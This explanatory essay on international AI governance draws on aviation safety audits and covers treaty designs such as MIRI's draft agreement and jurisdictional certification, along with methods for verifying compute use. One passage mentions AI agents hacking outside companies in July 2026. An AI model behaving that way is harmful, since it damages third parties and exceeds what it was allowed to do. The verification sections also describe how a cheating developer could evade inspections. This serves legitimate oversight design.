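It is hard to tell how many lives the audits have saved. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1975 despite far more flying, and the actual number is far below ICAO's projection from pre-1999 accident rates. But aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training all improved over the same period, and ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors". Annual deaths also vary too much to measure the audits' effect. Fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

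### Closing the market

The United States was assessing foreign aviation regulators before ICAO was, and by 1994 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had adopted a policy of publishing its ratings. FAA inspectors assess a country's aviation authority on the same eight elements. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, an authority receives Category 1 if it oversees its airlines in line with ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not.

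The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add services or routes. US airlines also had to stop selling seats under their own names on flights operated by Mexican airlines. Skift (2023) reported that Volaris had to freeze several planned routes and that Aeromexico could not use newly delivered aircraft on flights to the United States. The head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the industry's losses at more than $1 billion.

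Estimates of the lost business vary. Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) found that the three main Mexican airlines' share of the US-Mexico market fell from 32% to about 27%. A critic of the downgrade told Courthouse News that Mexican carriers' share had fallen from about 35% to between 16% and 18%, and that the FAA's technical grounds hid economic motives. Argus's figure is more credible because Argus names the airlines and the period. The critic's suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss than the critic's figure, since foreign competitors could add flights while Mexican airlines could not. A country that enforces a safety rule by closing its own market will often help its own companies, whatever its motives.

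The FAA also helped Mexico regain its Category 1 rating by sending teams of experts under technical assistance agreements, and it restored the rating in September 2023, after 28 months. Mexico's airlines had suffered because of their government's poor oversight, so they had a strong reason to want it fixed.

The European Union goes further and bans airlines. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) lists 154 banned airlines as of June 2026. Of these, 126 are from 16 countries whose authorities supervise them inadequately, 22 are Russian, and six are individual airlines from elsewhere. The EU relies on ICAO's standards but makes its own decisions. Its list includes airlines from four of the six countries with significant safety concerns at the end of 2024, but none from the other two, Bhutan and Ecuador.

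Kyrgyzstan came off the list in June 2026, after 20 years. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its officials. More recently, ch-aviation (2026) reported that the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. Market exclusion had pushed a government to act against its own companies, and an AI agreement would need to do the same. But the process took two decades, and Kyrgyzstan had little leverage over the EU.

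### The Boeing 737 MAX

No one could put the same pressure on the United States, and that mattered when its own regulator failed. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle with a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

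The FAA had too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft. Under a long-standing arrangement, it let selected Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, check much of the design on its behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. Key FAA officials did not understand the extent of these changes, and they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

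A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157. China grounded the model the next day, the EU the day after, and the United States a day after that.

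The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also obtained a 2016 internal survey answered by Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, nearly four in ten of whom reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

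Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because it had been routine for decades, including years when flying became much safer. The particular danger was that the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it when an earlier approval no longer fitted the aircraft. An AI regulator that let a developer test its own models would have the same problem each time the developer retrained one. The FAA had its own engineers who could have asked for a new analysis of MCAS, but most governments have few people who could do the same for a frontier model.

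ICAO's audits test whether a state has the laws, procedures and staff to certify aircraft. They do not repeat the engineering work behind each certificate, so they were not designed to catch the FAA's mistake in certifying the 737 MAX. Airworthiness, the audit area that includes certification, has the highest average score of any area, at 82.5%. The mistake spread abroad because other regulators recognised the FAA's certification and relied heavily on its work. They became more cautious afterwards. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the EU did so only in January 2021, after its own review of the design.

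### Certifying states that regulate AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states rather than companies or models. To be certified, a state would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Other states would restrict trade with uncertified states. The proposal also draws on international shipping rules and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

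Under the system, certified states would refuse to import AI products, or goods that embody AI, if any of the AI came from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law allows such measures to protect safety or national security, as long as governments do not use them as disguised protectionism. Mexican critics accused the FAA of this kind of protectionism.

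Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that each state license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A developer would have to describe a planned model to its national regulator before training it, and the risks would be assessed. Data centres would have to account for their chips and turn away unlicensed developers.

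In the example of Corvane, the imaginary developer with a hidden third data centre, the international auditors might start by examining its home government rather than counting its chips. They would ask whether the government had a licensing law, how many inspectors it employed, and what those inspectors had done about the 8,000 chips missing from the declared halls. Suppose the law is excellent but the regulator has four inspectors, none of whom has ever visited a data centre. The auditors would give the government a year to improve, and if it did nothing, the country would lose its certificate.

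Suppose also that the country earns $10 billion a year from AI exports, $8 billion of it from certified states, and that weak regulation is worth $3 billion a year to its companies. Without the certificate, the country loses $8 billion a year in exports to protect that $3 billion, and it also loses access to imported chips. Corvane's competitors at home, who have followed the rules, are losing their customers too, and press the government to act. The government hires inspectors, finds the third site and applies for a new certificate. If it can't recruit enough specialists, it could ask the international organisation to monitor Corvane on its behalf, a service that Trager and colleagues propose for smaller states.

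With the same figures, if one large market that buys $6 billion of those exports refuses to apply the restrictions, the loss falls to $2 billion and the government is better off leaving Corvane alone. Trager and colleagues try to prevent this by making enforcement itself a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from Corvane would lose its own certificate, which would make enforcement the default. They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a few key markets left, they could lead others to leave in turn.

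Jurisdictional certification is also meant to keep commercial secrets away from foreigners. National regulators would examine the most advanced developers, and the international organisation would examine the regulators. This should be more acceptable to the US and Chinese governments than foreign inspectors inside their leading laboratories. But everyone else would have to trust the national regulator, as they trusted the FAA. Trager and colleagues point out that a state could also assess foreign regulators itself, as the FAA does, but it could hardly assess a rival's regulator without learning something about the rival's AI.

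### Where AI differs from aviation

Aviation regulators mostly agree on what a safe aircraft has to do, because engineers can calculate the load on a wing and test the wing until it breaks. ICAO could therefore use the 2020 edition of its audit questions until the middle of 2025. There is some agreement on AI safety, such as on testing whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but Trager and colleagues described such evaluations in 2023 as an emerging field. They also note that setting a good standard may require secret knowledge of the latest methods, which the leading developers and their governments may not want to share. An AI organisation could certify that a state had a regulator long before there was agreement on what that regulator should require.

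Civil aviation also has a public process for learning from failures. ICAO's rules require independent investigations of serious accidents, which aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. In the MAX case, investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia helped expose what Boeing and the FAA had missed. But accident investigation has the lowest average score of any audit area, at 56%, because many states lack the laws, money or staff for it. No comparable worldwide duty to investigate exists for AI. When OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, no treaty obliged any state to send independent investigators or publish what they found.

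An airline has an unusually strong interest in safety because a crash is visible, kills its customers and may ruin it. In a European Commission survey published in June, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with an airline on the EU's air safety list. AI developers also lose customers when their products fail publicly, but the victims of an engineered pathogen might never have used the model that helped to make it. A developer that takes a risk and avoids disaster may gain a lead over its competitors, while its customers see only a better product. Boeing's conduct suggests that commercial pressure can override even aviation's stronger incentives for safety.

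Airlines had 85 accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, which gave regulators plenty of evidence about what goes wrong. Learning from each accident is much less suitable for a failure that the world might not recover from. For that kind of risk, AI regulators would have to act on near misses and laboratory tests, and developers have an incentive to keep both secret.

Keeping out an unsafe airline is also easier than keeping out unsafe AI. An aircraft has a registration number and has to land somewhere. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car, and someone can download a published model without going through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development. Chips are physical, so restricting them is more practical, though this would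 do little to a state that makes its own.

Trager and colleagues also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on flight safety, where they broadly align. Like the Chicago Convention, which excludes military aircraft, their proposal covers only civilian technology, partly because they expect military agreements to take longer. Market access is a strong incentive for a company that wants to sell its models abroad, but not for a government that trains a model for its own armed forces. That government may still need imported chips, however.

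## Which institutions have been proposed, and who would decide?

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would judge governments and leave developers to national regulators. In designs that go further, an agency could approve or stop training runs itself, or become the only place where anyone trains advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals into seven models by the job the new body would do. A design also has to settle who controls the body, because two agencies with the same inspectors and cameras could act very differently if two governments ran one and 193 ran the other.

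### A UN agency that certifies licences

The Millennium Project presented its survey participants with a design in which a developer would first have to show in an independent audit that its AGI is safe and aligned with recognised values. Its government would then issue a licence, and a UN AGI agency would certify the government's licensing procedure. Authorised third parties would carry out unannounced inspections afterwards. The agency, working with governments, could cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.

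Participants were lukewarm about national licensing procedures, the central part of this proposal. Only 39% rated them 9 or 10 out of 10 as a design feature, compared with 57% for making AGI comply with a future UN convention.

A similar plan reached the UN in May 2025. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, had convened an expert panel that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI, a global observatory and a system to certify safe AGI, and it wanted the UN to consider a convention and an agency. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, so its report is not independent support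 for the project's design.

The General Assembly could hold the session and set up the observatory by a vote, and the UN can bring all its members together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. Certifying their regulators would be much harder, because the Assembly cannot oblige states to submit to certification and a convention would bind only the countries that ratified it.

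### A council of two

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

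The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must notify the coalition in advance and give its staff access to the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

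These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the ban level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train larger successors.

To back up the training limits, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer that stayed within the chip limit could not break the ban quickly.

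Any state could join the coalition, but an Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would run it. The council would appoint the Director-General, set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites and have the power to amend the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join a council discussion if invited, but they would have no vote. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does with the IAEA.

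Scher and colleagues liken the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the comparison is too generous, because the Board could report Iran over the objections of China and Russia. The council is more like a Security Council with only two members, each holding a veto.

The veto matters most for inspections. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the whole council agrees, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. To compensate, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts. The technical staff must also give both governments everything they collect, which other countries have no right to receive.

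Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it stops either government from weakening the compute limits alone under short-term pressure. But a fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² within three years to hold back the same models. The Director-General could lower the limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Either government could therefore let the limits weaken by withholding its approval. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, partly so that the limits weaken more slowly.

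*Article III*, a near-identical text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite approach to voting. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. A 15-seat council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and none would have a veto. A majority could send inspectors to a suspected site. If ten members attended and all voted, six could confirm a new compute threshold even if the United States and China both objected. The opposite voting rules in two such similar drafts suggest that the technical plan does not determine who should be in charge.

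Scher and colleagues admit that neither version has the political backing it needs. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before developers in another country did. They suggest starting with joint declarations and confidence-building measures, and diplomacy has reached roughly that stage. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

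Some American critics think going further would be a serious mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that the United States, China and others are investing so much in AI because it could amplify a state's power. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude instead that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

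In a prisoner's dilemma, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if winning is worth less than it seems or a cheat expects to be caught and punished. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), the second article in the series, proposes constraints that can be verified, reported on and independently audited, which would raise the chance of catching a cheat. Dodge and Hochberg's premise does not settle the matter either, because a government that expects AI to strengthen its rival also has more to gain from limiting that rival. Much of the disagreement is about whether each side could detect the other's cheating in time.

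### One laboratory for the world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Member states would support a single, highly secure laboratory, forbid all other development of advanced AI and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as software that analyzes medical scans.

This would simplify inspection, because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a violation and nobody would have to judge whether the resulting model was safe. It would also end the race, if the ban held. But the world would depend on one institution's security and judgement. A thief who got in would take the most capable model in existence, and there would be no comparable team elsewhere to notice a mistake. The 2023 proposal sets aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

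Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call this type of design an "International Monopoly". They compare it with a non-proliferation regime and a verification regime, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. They add that some policies would be beneficial under all three.

A joint laboratory could also belong to a single alliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) explores a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It also discusses an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement that would limit the spread of advanced chips as the NPT limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Allies could set up a joint laboratory sooner than the whole world could. But China would have strong reason to respond with its own laboratory, and the race would then continue between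 two larger groups.

### Treaties that start small

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the existing proposals in 2025 and proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company was run. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

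The MIRI draft starts with a ban and allows exceptions, while the conditional treaty allows development until there is a reason to stop it. Governments would find the conditional treaty easier to sign because they give up little at first. It would be harder to carry out later, if an institute has to halt development at its own country's leading company on evidence that experts may dispute, with foreign competitors close behind. Scher and colleagues also reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once someone has trained such a model, inspectors must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

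Under a framework convention, states would first agree on aims, regular meetings and a secretariat, then negotiate binding limits in separate protocols that each state could join or refuse. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed such a convention for AI in 2024, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

The precedents are mixed. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on the chemicals that damaged it, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Ozone was the easier problem because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no substitute to sell.

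An AI treaty might copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it.

Klein and Patrick (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, consider several overlapping bodies instead of one agency. One might track chips, another set testing standards, and a third share scientific findings. A government that blocks one body can't stop the rest, and small groups can start before there is global agreement.

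Separate institutions can leave gaps between them. Suppose Corvane's government has joined a chip-tracking agreement but not a separate treaty on model testing. Inspectors find the third data centre and count its chips, but they have no right to run the pathogen test on the model inside. The chip agency reports an undeclared building, but the testing body has no jurisdiction, so Corvane continues to use the model.

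The table compares the designs that would create a new treaty body or network.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Mandate | Main powers | Route into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AGI agency | UN member states | Managers would include AGI experts and ethicists | Certify national licensing of nonmilitary AGI | Inspections; cutting off repeat offenders with governments' help | UN convention |
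| MIRI coalition | Any state | US–China council, by consensus | Prevent superintelligence | Ban, approve or pause training; inspect sites; restrict research | In stages, from a US–China declaration |
| International Superintelligence Agency | Any state | 15-seat council, by majority | Prevent superintelligence | Much the same as the MIRI coalition | Treaty |
| MAGIC | Signatory states | Members jointly | Develop advanced AI in one place | Sole right to develop it | Agreement with a moratorium on others |
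| Conditional AI safety treaty | States, ideally including the US and China | Network of national safety institutes | Oversee training above a compute threshold | Audit and pause | Treaty, with pauses only for unacceptable risk |
| Framework convention | Any state | Conference of the parties | Agree on aims first and limits later | Whatever each protocol grants | Convention, then protocols |

### The survey's five models

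The Millennium Project also asked its participants to rate how effective five models were likely to be. Each percentage is the share who rated that model high or very high.

| Model | High or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and non-profits, working with narrow AI systems that carry out the rules and report back | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some functions left to the UN's telecommunications and development agencies and the World Trade Organization | 47% |
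| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow and frontier AI and another for AGI | 41% |

Only ten percentage points separate the first-ranked model from the last. If all 229 respondents rated every model, that gap is about 23 people, and adjacent models differ by at most about nine. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way on each figure, and this sample was not random.

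Participants could also rate more than one model as effective. The five shares add up to 226%, so if everyone rated all five, the average participant considered more than two of them effective. Decentralised AGI scored only two points below a UN agency. Citing the 51% as a mandate would therefore misuse the ratings.

In written comments, some participants doubted that the UN could enforce anything on AGI when it had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or the use of landmines, or to make countries keep their promises on greenhouse gases. One thought the UN was the only feasible place for governance that includes everyone. Another preferred trade blocs and military alliances, which have more leverage over commercial and military research. A third asked who would regulate the regulators.

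### Speed, consent and abuse

A small council's main advantage is speed. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government has five days to explain itself and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. The IAEA's Board took fifteen months over its report on Iran.

But two governments would be making rules for everyone else's data centres, and a freeze would tend to preserve their lead over the rest of the world. The draft's remedies are a council that may expand, invitations to its discussions and the conference held every three years. These would let other countries state their views, but the two founders would decide whether to act on them, so the objection remains.

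An unequal treaty can still attract members. The NPT favours five nuclear-armed states, yet it has 191 parties, partly because the five promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That might persuade governments to join, but it would not protect them if the two founders later changed the terms. A version of the Montreal rule would protect them better, for example by requiring both the leading AI powers and a majority of the other parties to approve any permanent change. The Director-General could use the 30-day power to handle emergencies while they voted.

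A universal body risks deadlock. The International Superintelligence Agency's majority voting removes the formal veto, and a vote against a great power would carry more weight if many countries had cast it. This makes it easier to reach findings of fact, as the IAEA Board's vote on Iran shows, but it helps much less when the body has to act. A great power that lost the vote could refuse to admit the inspectors or leave the treaty, and it might well decline to join a council that could outvote it.

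A universal body would also have trouble recruiting. Uppsala University (2026) compares the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn in frontier AI. It also notes that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while inspection procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, and concludes that a multilateral treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate. An agency that could not afford one would have to borrow specialists from the leading AI countries, so its members would vote equally on evidence that a few of them had supplied.

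Any body strong enough to enforce limits could also misuse its power. The MIRI draft calls for gathering chips into known buildings, monitoring training and tracking researchers, all of which an authoritarian government would find useful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the current course is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, and between one and ten people might control it.

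Their comparison depends on a scenario they consider unlikely. The few people in charge would gain that power only if they could control the system, and the case for the ban rests on expecting that they could not. The comparison is still a fair reply to anyone who thinks companies will soon solve the control problem. For anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, the agreement creates a definite risk of surveillance to prevent a speculative risk.

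Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Narrow powers would help, but the draft lets the council widen them. Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. That shows a government could do the monitoring, but it offers little reassurance about how governments use such powers.

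Shared control works well against abuses that would benefit one founder at the other's expense. If the United States wanted an exemption for a huge military training run, China could veto it, and neither could easily turn the technical staff against the other. Shared control does nothing to prevent abuses that benefit both, such as keeping chips from a third country whose companies compete with theirs. That country could complain, but the Executive Council would judge the complaint by consensus, so each founder could block a finding against itself. An independent tribunal, and powers that expired on a fixed date unless members renewed them, would provide stronger protection.

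The draft has no expiry date. A government that believed the coalition was abusing its authority could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters.

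## How would inspectors check what computing power is used for?

Under the MIRI draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to judge the size of a training run mostly from information supplied by the people asking for permission. Any agreement with a compute threshold has this difficulty. Inspectors would need to find the chips and then work out what they were being used for.

### Why most proposals rest on chips

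Chips have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, whereas a developer can send training methods and data across a border in seconds. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each, and frontier development takes thousands of them. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a US House committee that American data centres were reaching a gigawatt of power and deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

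An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and supporting equipment are included. The 8,000 chips missing from the declared halls of Corvane, the imaginary developer, would need about 11 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. An electricity company would know about a customer that large. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts and could run in the back room of an office.

Both the manufacture and the ownership of the chips are concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, and attributes the lead to Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories. Because of this concentration, fewer governments have to agree before monitoring can work.

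### From the factory to the data hall

Suppose an agreement is in force and TSMC has just finished a batch of chips. TSMC reports how many working chips the batch contains, and Nvidia reports each chip's serial number and buyer. The buyer's government registers the building that will house them. Inspectors visit, check the chips' serial numbers against the register and put cameras at the exits so that no chip leaves unseen. If the factory's total is higher than the register's, somebody has chips that the inspectors don't know about.

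Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey of methods, that inspectors could start using visits and cameras immediately. They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a covert site may be hard to spot and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A search for one enormous building could therefore miss the run.

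Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues point out that these chips will matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, whatever their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since each great power would assume that the other was holding some back. Their draft would combine sales records with mandatory reporting, power data, intelligence and inspections to find the older chips.

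A chip could also help confirm its location by answering signals from servers at known places. The delay before each reply would show the chip's maximum distance from the server. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 km. Inspectors would not have to visit the company, and they would learn only the chip's general location. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could use it to make another device answer from somewhere else.

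### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to confirm that its declared work is real and permitted, and that no other work is going on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
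|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What code, data and model a chip used | Some versions are common; strong ones need research and perhaps new chips | Both sides must trust the chip's supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
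| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs research and secure computers for the analysis | Operators may disguise one job as another |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Ready | Loyal accomplices keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | In use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

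The sensor layer relies on re-running a sample of the declared work. While training a model, Corvane would save a copy of the weights every hour or so and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it could not swap the copy later. The inspectors would then pick an hour at random, load the weights from the start of that hour into a computer that both sides trust, run the same code on the same data, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

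Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the work instead of repeating the whole run. If Corvane had faked 5% of the hours, and re-running a faked hour always exposed it, 60 random checks would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing every fake. In practice, chips round numbers slightly differently between runs, so inspectors must allow small mismatches, and a cheat could try to keep its fakes within that allowance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem.

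Inspectors then add up the chip-hours. Corvane's 22,000 declared chips provide about 15.8 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 96% of them, about 630,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. An H100 doing useful work at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the gap could conceal about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just short of the run that the MIRI draft would ban. Accounting for chip time therefore involves measurement error, as nuclear inspections do at plants handling powder or liquid, even though counting the chips does not.

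Power readings help tell busy chips from idle ones. They may also help distinguish training, in which thousands of chips tend to work and pause together, from answering customers, which rises and falls with demand. But Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone would probably not be enough against a government determined to deceive. They expect better results if inspectors could briefly see the code, because inspectors could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

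A simpler option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full update at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes, while an answer to a customer may be a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group an outside connection that is only fast enough for text. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods, and it requires only minor changes to existing technology.

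It would do less to restrain reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that reward a model for good answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that much of this work is generating and scoring attempts, which needs little communication. A developer could generate the attempts on monitored chips and calculate the changes to the model's weights at a small hidden site. Inspectors would see the monitored data centre producing text, as the developer had declared.

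Staff could reveal what instruments miss. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one did. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government could choose the 200 for their loyalty or threaten their families. Baker and colleagues therefore examine how to protect whistleblowers from states as well as from employers.

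The six layers can compensate for one another only where their weaknesses differ. A faulty security feature in one company's chips could disable that layer across most of the world's data centres at once, and inspectors can't meter the power used by a building they haven't found. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in the full set, but warn that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

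Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of work. One exception was a version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip and can control which other chips it communicates with. They thought that, with funding, engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. By August 2026, advocates of a slowdown were still proposing approaches that did not need such devices.

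### Inspectors inside the laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes "whole-lab inspection", the main proposal that needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Many companies already record employees' screens and log every experiment, so much of the task would be sharing existing records. AI agents could search these records for suspicious activity.

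People with this access could enforce rules that cannot be checked with a power meter. They could find out which jobs used the most compute and ask whether AI agents were using that compute to improve other AI. They could check how long agents worked without supervision, or whether a company was training a model for medicine or for hacking. They would still need chip records to find any laboratory the host country had left off the list.

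Whole-lab inspection is the most technically convincing plan for the next few years, because every part of it already exists somewhere. It also demands the most from governments, which would have to let a rival's inspectors read their most valuable companies' messages.

### Protecting secrets

Inspection methods differ greatly in how much they reveal. A power meter shows roughly how heavily a data center is being used. To re-run a training job, the inspectors' computer needs the code, the data and the model weights, which together are most of what is worth stealing from an AI company.

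The usual technical remedy is to have a computer check the secret data and reveal only the outcome. Both sides would secure a small cluster, Corvane would load the sample into it, and the cluster would output only whether the results matched. Some Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which can restrict a chip to running code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and call a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order". If the cluster's chips came from an American company, Chinese officials would want proof that they had no back door. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems.

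AI Frontiers argues that openness would do little harm, because employees move between companies and foreign intelligence services can already bribe insiders or hack networks. That may be true of general ideas, but theft is slow and uncertain, while an inspector would get a complete and current view every day.

AI Frontiers also compares its plan with the inspections in which Russia and the United States counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted objects under covers that hid the design, while reading an AI company's code is closer to reading a warhead's blueprints. Chemical inspections are a limited model for a similar reason. The host of a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but logging off the computers in an AI laboratory would hide what the inspectors had come to see.

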